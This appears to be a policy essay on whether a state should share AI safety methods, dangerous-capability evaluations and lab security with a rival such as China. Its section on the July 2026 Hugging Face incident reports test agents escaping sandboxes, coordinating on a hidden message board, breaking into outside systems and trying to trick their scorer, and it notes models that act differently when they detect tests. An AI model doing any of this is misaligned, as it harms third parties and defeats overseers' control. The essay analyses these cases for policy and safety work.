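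The answer can depend even on how a test is scored. Calibration means being as confident as one is likely to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Calibration had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common measure that also rewards being right more often. The correlation was 20 percent on a measure that removes that reward. A government that wanted to share "calibration methods" would need to know which of these scores the methods improved.

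These figures don't show which methods are safe to share, because the study compared different models' test scores and didn't measure how applying a safety method changed a model's capability. A high correlation suggests that greater capability raises the safety score, not that training a model to do well on ETHICS would make it better at designing weapons. The weaker negative figures are also uncertain. With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39 percent in either direction one time in twenty, so the −31 percent for jailbreaks may mean no relationship. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement as training methods change.

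The figures are more useful for deciding where a rival needs help. If a safety score rises with capability, a recipient that builds bigger models will improve on it without help, and sharing only makes that happen sooner. More capable models scored worse on sycophancy and knowledge of bioweapons. A rival that works mainly on capability won't fix these problems as a side effect, and could take a long time to fix them even if it tries. In the earlier formula for sharing, $T_s$ is long for these problems, which makes them better candidates for help.

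### What safety training costs

Capability spillover and the alignment tax both describe how a safety method changes a model's performance. Spillover is an improvement and the tax is a decline, so a sharer who worries only about spillover should prefer methods with a tax.

InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training. The model then did better than GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still lagged on translation and some reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one worked less well.

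This repair is more sensitive to share than the basic method because it is a technique for training models well and has little to do with safety. A developer with only the basic method gets a better-behaved model that has lost some ability, while one who also knows the repair avoids that loss. A sharer could withhold the repair, but the method it offered would then weaken a rival's models more than its own.

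The losses can also appear where nobody is checking for them. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse calibrated than the base models they were made from, apparently because they had been trained for agreeable conversation. Their calibration error was about 11.5 percent larger on average. This is a loss of safety as well as performance, since a doctor who consults a model needs to know when it is unsure.

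A tax on capability makes a safety method safer to share but harder to get developers to use, because competition pushes them to release the most capable model they can. Both OpenAI studies warn that such a tax may limit adoption, and Lightman and colleagues welcomed the negative tax on process supervision because it could encourage developers to use the method. But when the adopter is a rival power, a gain in capability is the spillover that the sharer fears, so the methods a rival most wants are often the ones the sharer most wants to withhold.

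### Methods that mostly take something away

Some safety methods make a model do less than it could. These are the closest thing in AI to a lock, though some are more like one than others.

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining. This doesn't give the model any new abilities. But the training uses the same techniques and infrastructure as the rest of RLHF, so hands-on help with it reveals much more than a written set of requests and good refusals. Developers elsewhere can already train basic refusals. The difficulty is making them hold up against people who try to get around them. In the 2024 jailbreak tests, more capable models weren't reliably better at resisting, which suggests that capability alone doesn't solve this.

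A misuse classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Because it doesn't change the model's weights, an engineer can add it to a finished system and later remove it, which makes it more like a PAL than any kind of alignment training is. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those but also blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. A recipient gains no capability from a classifier, but a copy of the sharer's own would expose the sharer's defences.

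A classifier works only while the developer controls the computers running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. Ouyang and colleagues similarly noted in 2022 that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can restrict its uses and cut off people who abuse it, while harmful uses of a released model are hard to limit. Classifiers are therefore a poor fit for developers who release their weights, as several leading Chinese companies do.

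Filtering the training data suits such developers better, because a model can't easily pass on what it never learned. Ouyang and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2021, in which researchers wrote a list of harmful phrases and used a language model to estimate how likely each phrase was to follow a given document. They removed the documents that the phrases were likely to follow and trained a new model on the rest. The new model produced less harmful text and was slightly worse at predicting language.

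That experiment dealt with offensive text. The WMDP results suggest why filtering might matter more for weapons. More capable models knew more about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer attacks, and the correlations between capability and a good safety score were −88, −81 and −86 percent, respectively. Ordinary progress adds this knowledge, so someone has to remove it or keep it out.

Developers filter training data for safety, but also to improve its quality by removing spam and badly written pages. If the sharer hands over a fast and accurate filtering tool, the recipient can change its definition of a bad document and use it to train a better model. A list of topics to exclude wouldn't help the recipient do this, although the recipient would learn from it which knowledge the sharer considers dangerous.

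The table compares the methods. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above, since nobody has directly measured how much a rival gains.

| Method | What sharing it reveals | Likely capability gain for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | How to collect ratings and train on them | Large in 2022, small now for the basic method, larger for unpublished data and training tricks |
| Process supervision | How to mark reasoning and use the marks to choose answers | Moderate, and easy to separate from the safety purpose |
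| Interpretability findings | How trained models work inside | Usually close to none, occasionally a new and cheaper design |
| Refusal training | What the model should decline, and some training skill | Small on paper, larger with hands-on help |
| Misuse classifier | What the sharer blocks and how to test its defences | Close to none |
| Filtering hazardous data | Which knowledge the sharer considers dangerous | A slight loss, unless the recipient reuses the tool to improve its data |

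Most of these rows cover a range because the form of sharing matters as much as the method. For example, the paper by Lightman and colleagues on human-marked steps explains process supervision in a few pages, but it also describes how to get 2.6 times as much from each human mark by showing people convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones. That technique would help almost any project in which people label data. A sharer could have explained process supervision and left the technique out.

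### A controllable model for whom?

A safety method that passes every test of this kind and leaves a model's exam scores unchanged could still make the model more useful to the recipient's army or police. A general who wouldn't use a model that ignored one order in twenty might use one that ignored one in ten thousand, like the navy that installs an AI steering system only once it is fairly reliable.

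RAND expects more robust and controllable AI to be used in critical civilian and military work, and notes that this could make China a more formidable competitor. Capability tests would not detect this gain, because they measure what a model can do, and military users also care how dependably it does it. In the break-even rule, the gain would appear partly as higher use, $k$, and partly as a larger cost, $C$.

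InstructGPT showed the same problem on a small scale. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when they told it to be toxic. The training had made it better at following both kinds of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that models that follow a user's intentions better are also easier to misuse, and said that their models would usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm.

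The same researchers openly acknowledged whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. They had written the instructions for the contractors, and the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A ministry that wanted a chatbot to praise the government could use the same method with contractors who rated such praise highly.

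Refusal training, classifiers and data filters are even easier to use for repression, though sharing them gives away the least capability. A filter that removes documents about nerve agents can also remove documents about a massacre, and a classifier that detects requests for help with a bomb can be retrained to detect requests for help with a protest. Human rights groups may therefore worry most about sharing these methods, even if defence ministries worry least about it.

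It is less clear how much a sharer would add to repression. A government that has censored the internet for decades has its own filters and experienced staff to run them, so a foreign method would probably make only a small difference. It may make a larger difference to military reliability, which is hard to achieve and which the sharer's engineers may understand better. A sharer could reduce both problems by choosing methods that target a specific danger, such as a list of chemical weapons topics to filter out. Such a list is harder to turn against dissidents than a general tool for making a model obey.

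### When an AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of alignment research, so a developer could share the results without sharing the systems that helped produce them. In a small-scale example from 2023, Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford enough human labels for a fair comparison between process and outcome supervision. They instead used their largest reward model, built on GPT-4, to label training data for smaller models.

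That project produced a finding, a dataset and a reward model, and the first two were easy to share. The finding, that marking steps works better, can be stated in a sentence, and OpenAI put the human marks online for anyone to use. Sharing the reward model that took over the marking would have meant releasing a version of GPT-4, then the company's best language model, whose weights OpenAI has never released.

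With a fully automated researcher, the difference would be much greater. It would think of ways to make models safer, write the code, run the experiments and report what worked. The sharer could give the report to a rival like any other paper. But the system would be one of the most capable models in existence, so the sharer would have to withhold it.

An automated safety researcher would also be dual-use. It needs a score to optimise, and if its owner replaces a safety score with a mathematics score, the same system becomes an automated capability researcher. The owner might even do this without noticing, because several of the safety scores in the table from Ren and colleagues rise with capability. A system told to raise a model's score on TruthfulQA could succeed by making the model more capable in general, and report this as a safety result. A recipient who then adopted the method would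 get a capability gain that neither side had recognised. Scores that don't follow capability, such as sycophancy, are safer targets, and the results are safer to share.

If an AI system developed the method, the sharer's engineers may have less tacit knowledge to pass on. The recipient would have to rely on the written result and check it with its own experiments. That makes leaks through visiting engineers less likely, but it also removes the most dependable way to ensure that the method works for the recipient.

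A recipient who wanted more than a report might ask the sharer to run the automated researcher on the recipient's model. The sharer would keep the system and send back only its answers, much as American scientists once guided French ones without showing them a design. The recipient would have to let a rival's AI system study its model closely, including the weaknesses safety researchers look for. The recipient would also learn something about the system from the quality of its answers.

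Decisions about sharing would also matter more, because a country with good automated researchers might find safety methods that a rival without them would take years to discover. The first country's human experts would have to judge many more methods in the same amount of time.

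## Can tests for dangerous abilities be shared without teaching those abilities?

A test for a dangerous ability has to describe that ability in some detail, and a rival might use the description to build it. Evaluations can therefore be risky to share, even though they look safer than alignment training because they measure a model without changing it. Sheehan says that in some areas there is only a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to create it. The risk depends on which parts of the evaluation the rival receives.

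### The parts of an evaluation

To find out whether a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network, a government would start with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what they can already do, and where they would need help. Sharing a one-sentence version reveals only what the government is worried about, but a complete version is partly a plan for the attack because it lists the steps in order and identifies the hardest ones.

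The evaluators then turn the steps into tasks. They might build an imitation hospital network and ask the model to open a particular file. A rival could use the tasks for practice and to learn which skills the sharer thinks an attacker needs.

The answer key records what counts as success. For the imitation network, the key might be a random password that is stored in the file and useless anywhere else. For a written question about a dangerous subject, the key is the correct answer, which a rival may want more than the question.

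During elicitation, evaluators try different instructions, tools and numbers of attempts until the model does as well as it can. A serious attacker would do the same, so a test without elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A rival could use the same techniques to get better work out of its own models.

Scoring turns the model's output into a number. A program can check whether the model found the password, but a human expert or a judge model, a second AI system that follows written marking instructions, has to score longer answers. A rival can learn from those instructions what an expert looks for in a good answer. The results show how well a particular model did, which is sensitive if the model belongs to the sharer.

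The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts the parts of an AI biology test by who should see them. The public gets the research question, the general method, harmless sample tasks and the main findings. Trusted experts, companies and agencies also get complete threat models and detailed methods. Private datasets and the specific weaknesses of a model stay with the few people who need them. A rival government isn't a trusted party, but it can already read whatever is public, so the dispute is over whether it should also get any of the material meant for trusted parties.

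### Elicitation tricks that work outside the test

A small change in instructions can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answers of a large version of InstructGPT. Without any retraining, the model's share of correct answers rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on another. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models, so a technique that is useful in tests now improves ordinary products.

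Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, uses more elaborate techniques. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. Sharing them would therefore give a large capability gain to a country short of advanced chips.

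However, Kojima published the step-by-step instruction as a way to make models reason better, and evaluators then adopted it for safety tests. A rival's own engineers also want high scores, so they probably know most of the techniques an evaluator would use. For those techniques, the time $T_c$ that the recipient would need to find the capability insight by itself is close to zero, so the sharer gives up very little by sharing them. The sensitive cases are techniques that evaluators discover themselves while testing their most advanced models.

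Many experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted to publish the elicitation methods used in tests, but not enough of them agreed, so the Forum's brief reserves the details for trusted parties. As a compromise, it suggests that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

A sharer can also explain how to run elicitation experiments without revealing its best techniques. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, recommends separate tasks for exploring, tuning and final measurement in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). With 200 tasks, evaluators might explore with 4, adjust their instructions on 150 and report results only from the other 46. If they tuned and measured on the same tasks, they could mistake the effect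 of instructions that suit only those tasks for a real ability. The network has put this guide online, so Chinese evaluators can already read it.

### Tests that become training targets

A developer could also train a model on the test itself, as in the cyberattack example from RAND's commentary. The model would learn roughly one fact from a multiple-choice question and its answer. It could learn much more from a simulated network with an automatic scorer, because it can attempt the same break-in thousands of times and the developer can reward each success. Realistic tasks and quick, reliable scoring make a test useful for both evaluation and training.

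A rival can benefit from a shared test even if it never trains on the test's tasks. It could test every new version of its model, keep the one that is best at the dangerous task and build on it. Bucknall and colleagues describe the risk that a test gives a developer a measure to guide its work. The scores would work like the negative guidance that American scientists gave the French.

Developers like to beat one another on well-known benchmarks, so a difficult public test of a dangerous ability might also encourage them to improve that ability. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the same competition could be useful if the test measures safe behaviour instead.

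### Hazardous details and revealing results

Some tests are dangerous to share even if no one trains a model on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute post on the website of Canada's industry ministry, says an effective test may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computers. The post advises against publishing these but would allow evaluators to share them with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need.

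A major power already has its own weapons scientists, so it might learn little from test questions about weapons. But sharing a test gives thieves and terrorists a second place to steal it from. A test can also reveal secrets unrelated to AI. A realistic test of whether a model could disrupt the American power grid would have to describe how the grid's defences work, which the United States wouldn't want China to know.

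Test results reveal how capable the sharer's own models are. If the United States announced that its best model could complete a long cyberattack without help, China would learn that such a model was possible and how large the American lead was. Publishing only reassuring results wouldn't fully solve this, because a rival would soon treat silence as a sign that a model had done well on a test of a dangerous ability.

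Openness about capabilities can also make a race less risky, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. But a government that expects a small lead to be decisive has good reason to keep its results secret.

### Asking about something nearby

Evaluators can reduce the hazardous detail in a test by asking about related knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for biology, chemistry and computer security, with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is close to it, or is part of it. Similarly, a baker could check whether an applicant can make a wedding cake by asking about oven temperatures and icing rather than the recipe.

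Experts from at least two organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The work cost more than $200,000.

A model that scores low on these proxy questions probably lacks the knowledge to be much help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a sequence of steps. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to know more of this material, so proxy questions are better for clearing weak models than for judging the most advanced ones, which governments worry about most.

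Li and colleagues also used the questions to develop a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model while keeping most of its general ability. A developer who wanted to add such knowledge could use the model's score on the same questions to check progress. This would be of limited help because the questions test a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model could learn every answer and still lack the most dangerous details.

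### Holding back the questions

Evaluators can publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of the published questions correctly but only 60 percent of similar secret ones. Its developer has probably trained it on the published questions, deliberately or by accident.

The hidden set has to be fairly large for this to work. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be from 74 to 89 percent, so a difference of a few points between its scores on the published and hidden questions would mean little. ISED also warns that developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, and concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the test.

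Some evaluators add a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that makes the test easy to find in training data. The string helps a careful developer remove the test, but it doesn't stop a developer from deliberately training on the test. Hidden questions let the sharer detect that a rival has trained on the published questions, but they don't prevent that training either.

A protected test environment can keep all the questions hidden. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of systems that keep test data private during an evaluation. In one possible arrangement, the sharer loads its questions onto a sealed computer, the recipient loads its model, and only a score comes out. Both sides would have to trust the computer. The recipient might fear that the computer would copy the model weights, much as Pakistani officials feared a kill switch in an American lock.

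A recipient that can test one version of its model after another gets some guidance even from a sealed computer. The sharer could limit the number of tests and report only whether each version was above or below a danger threshold. A recipient that tested three versions would then get only three yes-or-no answers. An open-weight model avoids the problem of access, because the sharer can download it, run the test itself and send the developer only the result.

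### Inspect and the joint exercises

The software that runs a test is usually much less sensitive than the tasks in it. UK AISI's Inspect is a free program that sends tasks to a model, handles errors, records everything the model does and scores the answers. It comes with many public tests, and evaluators can add their own. A Chinese institute could therefore use Inspect to run secret tasks written by Chinese biologists, and neither country would see the other's questions. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on frameworks like Inspect or Singapore's similar Project Moonshot would probably avoid the risks of sharing elicitation methods or ready-made tests.

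An international network of AI safety institutes used both programs in a pilot exercise in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The network has since dropped "safety institutes" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the network's second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

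The third and largest exercise, also in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led a group that used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Britain led another group that tested agents' hacking skills with two public task sets, Cybench and Intercode.

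The agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of the English tests, and overall did slightly worse in other languages. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99 percent. UK AISI cautions that the exercises used different models and topics, so the drop only suggests that agents are harder to make safe. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. In most languages the judges were too lenient, so a developer that relied on them would have overestimated its agents' safety.

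In the hacking tests, the two models ran into software faults in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. Letting the models process 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes.

A rival that learned these lessons would be less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one, and the lessons wouldn't help it build a weapon. They are already public in the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which includes an appendix on the software faults. The participants could publish them because they used public tests and didn't name the models. The exercise therefore gives little evidence about sharing hazardous tasks or working with a rival. Even within this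 friendly network, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the British and American institutes withhold some kinds of information.

Taking part in a joint exercise also doesn't necessarily teach an institute to run tests on its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. A country that wants to limit what a rival learns about its methods could offer the rival a similar role, but the rival might then remain unable to test its own models well.

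More recent work has involved fewer countries. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. They were following up on a problem from the third exercise, where agents could mishandle private information even when nobody was trying to trick them. The work also let the two institutes exchange expertise.

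### How much of a test to release

Sheehan calls technical discussions about testing "delicate but doable". He thinks methods of testing for dangerous new abilities could be among the most valuable things the United States and China exchange. In RAND's commentary, Elmgren considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss topics such as risk management and red lines, the thresholds beyond which a model's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern. Neither divides an evaluation into parts, but their arguments suggest roughly this division.

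| Part of the test | What Sheehan's view would release | What Elmgren's view would release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The danger and a general account of how it could arise | The danger, stated as a red line |
| Tasks | Harmless examples, and perhaps proxy questions | None |
| Answer key | Answers to the harmless examples | None |
| Elicitation | General methods, if they add little capability | None |
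| Scoring | The method and its known errors | The level at which a model causes concern, without the scoring method |
| Results | General findings about risks and safeguards | Lessons from incidents, without test scores |

Sheehan has the stronger case on general methods of elicitation and scoring. The network has published much of this material since Elmgren wrote in January 2025, so withholding it from China would achieve little. Elmgren's caution makes more sense for realistic tasks with automatic scorers, because a rival could easily use them for training. Sheehan might well agree, since he wants any exchange to favour safety heavily over capability.

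Red lines also depend on technical matters. If two governments agree that nobody should release a model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself, each needs a way to tell when a model has that ability. If they don't discuss testing, one might give a model a single attempt at each task while the other gives it a hundred, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Sheehan's two examples of dangers to test for, discovering new pathogens and deliberately evading human control, would need different precautions. A pathogen test may contain hazardous biological information. A test for evading control needs no weapons secrets, but it can stop working if its tasks spread. Developers might accidentally train later models on the tasks, and according to the network's guide, models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A model that recognised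 the tasks might behave well on them but badly elsewhere. For this kind of test, the sharer would do better to explain how it designs the tasks and let the recipient write its own.

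## Should a rival be helped to secure its laboratories and model weights?

Better security adds even less to what a model can do than a shared test does. Requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, for example, doesn't make the model better at chemistry. Security would be among the first things to share if capability spillover were the only concern. But a laboratory that can keep out criminals may also keep out the sharer's intelligence services, reducing what the sharer can see, steal or disrupt.

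Developers also need security that keeps AI agents from getting out. The agents they train and test write and run their own code, and have to be kept inside the computers set aside for them. This kind of security does much less to keep out a foreign spy.

### One badly guarded copy is enough

Suppose criminals copy the weights of an unreleased Chinese model. They can run it without the developer's misuse classifiers, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and sell copies to other governments. The harm to Americans depends on how good the model is. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, cites a Stanford University report that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". If so, a thief who can't get into an American laboratory could steal a model that is nearly as good from a Chinese one.

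Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a leading model's weights from an American laboratory and, independently, a 10 percent chance of stealing them from a Chinese one. Their chance of succeeding at one or both is about 11.8 percent. Halving the American risk would lower this only to 10.9 percent, while halving the Chinese risk would lower it to 6.9 percent.

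AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax and argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because the Chinese state can watch its own citizens closely. If so, the United States would gain more by guarding its own weights first.

Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so protecting those weights from theft matters only in the weeks or months between training and release.

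### What happened at Hugging Face

The case for helping a rival contain its agents is stronger, and it rests on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The agents got around the isolation, set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into outside systems.

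Three investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The purpose the agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

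Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Such a delay could be dangerous between rivals. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and the victim had been an American hospital, American officials might have spent those days believing that China had attacked on purpose, while Chinese officials honestly denied it. VOA reports a cross-border case in which Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting such incidents, but a government can report only the incidents its companies have noticed.

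OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. Several lessons in its account would help a rival without exposing anyone's defences. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a software outage in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Their staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

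The test itself also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A rival could learn from this to watch for agents leaving messages for one another, make sure whoever notices tells the security team, and give agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task.

But helping a rival with containment has limits. The METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report can't show which defence would have stopped the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI plans stricter isolation, but also more alignment training and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. Risk compensation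 could also offset part of the gain, since a developer who trusts its sandboxes may run more dangerous tests in them.

### What the sharer would expose and stop seeing

A company that explains exactly how it protects its weights also tells thieves what they have to get past. American officials feared something similar when China asked for nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues therefore say that each developer must keep its specific measures confidential, but they think rivals could still work together on general standards. Countries have done this for encryption through the International Organization for Standardization, agreeing on common requirements while each kept its own secure systems.

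Even general standards would make the recipient harder to watch. AI Frontiers gives the example of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. DeepSeek attributed the model partly to better algorithms. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but an intelligence service usually needs access to a company's files or staff to learn about a new algorithm.

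With poor information, the United States might miss a real Chinese breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that China was racing for a decisive lead. Emery-Xu's work on technology races suggests that ignorance of a rival's capabilities usually makes a race riskier. Someone who thinks American spying keeps the race calmer therefore has a reason to leave Chinese laboratories fairly easy to infiltrate.

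China would see this differently, because a spy who can read about a rival's progress can often copy the work too. Inspections might replace some of the spying. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing checks, modelled on nuclear inspections, that would let outsiders assess a laboratory's security without access to the weights. Such a check could reassure the United States that criminals were unlikely to steal a Chinese model, but it wouldn't reveal how capable the model was.

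### The argument for leaving rivals open to sabotage

A more ambitious objection comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that defeated every other state's nuclear deterrent, and its rivals couldn't trust a promise never to use them. The rivals would therefore wreck the project before it succeeded, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if that failed. Knowing this, each state has a reason not to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

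Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects are vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that they are. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

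American security help would undermine this plan even if it involved no work on models. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that wants to resist sabotage to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. With American help, China could spend less on defences and put the money and engineers into capabilities instead. They would also treat a rush to secure a project as evidence of hostile intent, but that evidence would be much harder to interpret if the United States had supplied some of the defences.

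Making a project resistant to hackers but not to missiles creates a further danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and be far less stable. A state that could no longer interfere quietly might have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. Wildeford rejects the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and with Oscar Delaney he has questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, since it would be about as badly off if it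 stopped its programme as if it lost the programme to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they don't believe a state would press on regardless if it expected rivals to keep escalating, and that even if one did, threats could push it towards less risky methods and slow it down. David Abecassis doubts that there would be time to respond, because automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

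The reply to Rehman is weaker than the other two because it rests mainly on a belief about how governments would weigh the threat. A state under attack might respond by rushing or by hiding its work.

Rehman's co-authors on that critique, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, want to promote stability by making AI projects harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A government whose nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack because they are on submarines has less reason to launch them at the first alarm. If AI projects work the same way, confidence that its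 data centres could survive sabotage would give China less reason to strike American ones early, and some security help would make both sides safer.

The comparison with submarines is imperfect because submarines that survive an attack preserve an existing balance, while a data centre that survives sabotage might go on to produce the lead that other states fear. Resilience is therefore a better argument for helping a rival secure today's systems than for helping it secure a project close to fully automated research.

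The sabotage objection is strongest against help that protects data centres and chip supplies from disruption. It is weaker against help with sandboxing AI agents or with rules that stop a single employee from copying the weights, because neither measure protects against a missile strike or an attack on the power supply.

### When the recipient is the suspected thief

American companies also accuse some of the likely recipients of copying from them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic acknowledged that it is a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that the three companies had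 obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the American government took up the charge in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. His memo told federal departments to share intelligence about this with American developers but, according to The Next Web, announced no sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says a bill in Congress would go further by creating a public list of those responsible and authorising sanctions against them.

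China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models. Both governments could be partly right. Anthropic has a commercial motive to accuse its competitors, and outsiders can't examine its records, but the accusations could still be true.

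Helping DeepSeek protect its own weights would teach it almost nothing about copying Claude through distillation. The suspected copiers didn't need to break into a server, because they could ask Claude questions and keep the answers. But explaining how Anthropic spots suspicious accounts could help a copier avoid detection.

If the accusation is correct, it adds to the case for help, because a model trained on Claude's answers has acquired some of Claude's abilities, and anyone who steals that model gets them too. The political effect probably matters more in practice, since few members of Congress who want sanctions on a company for theft would also vote to improve its security.

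### Help against criminals, but not against spies

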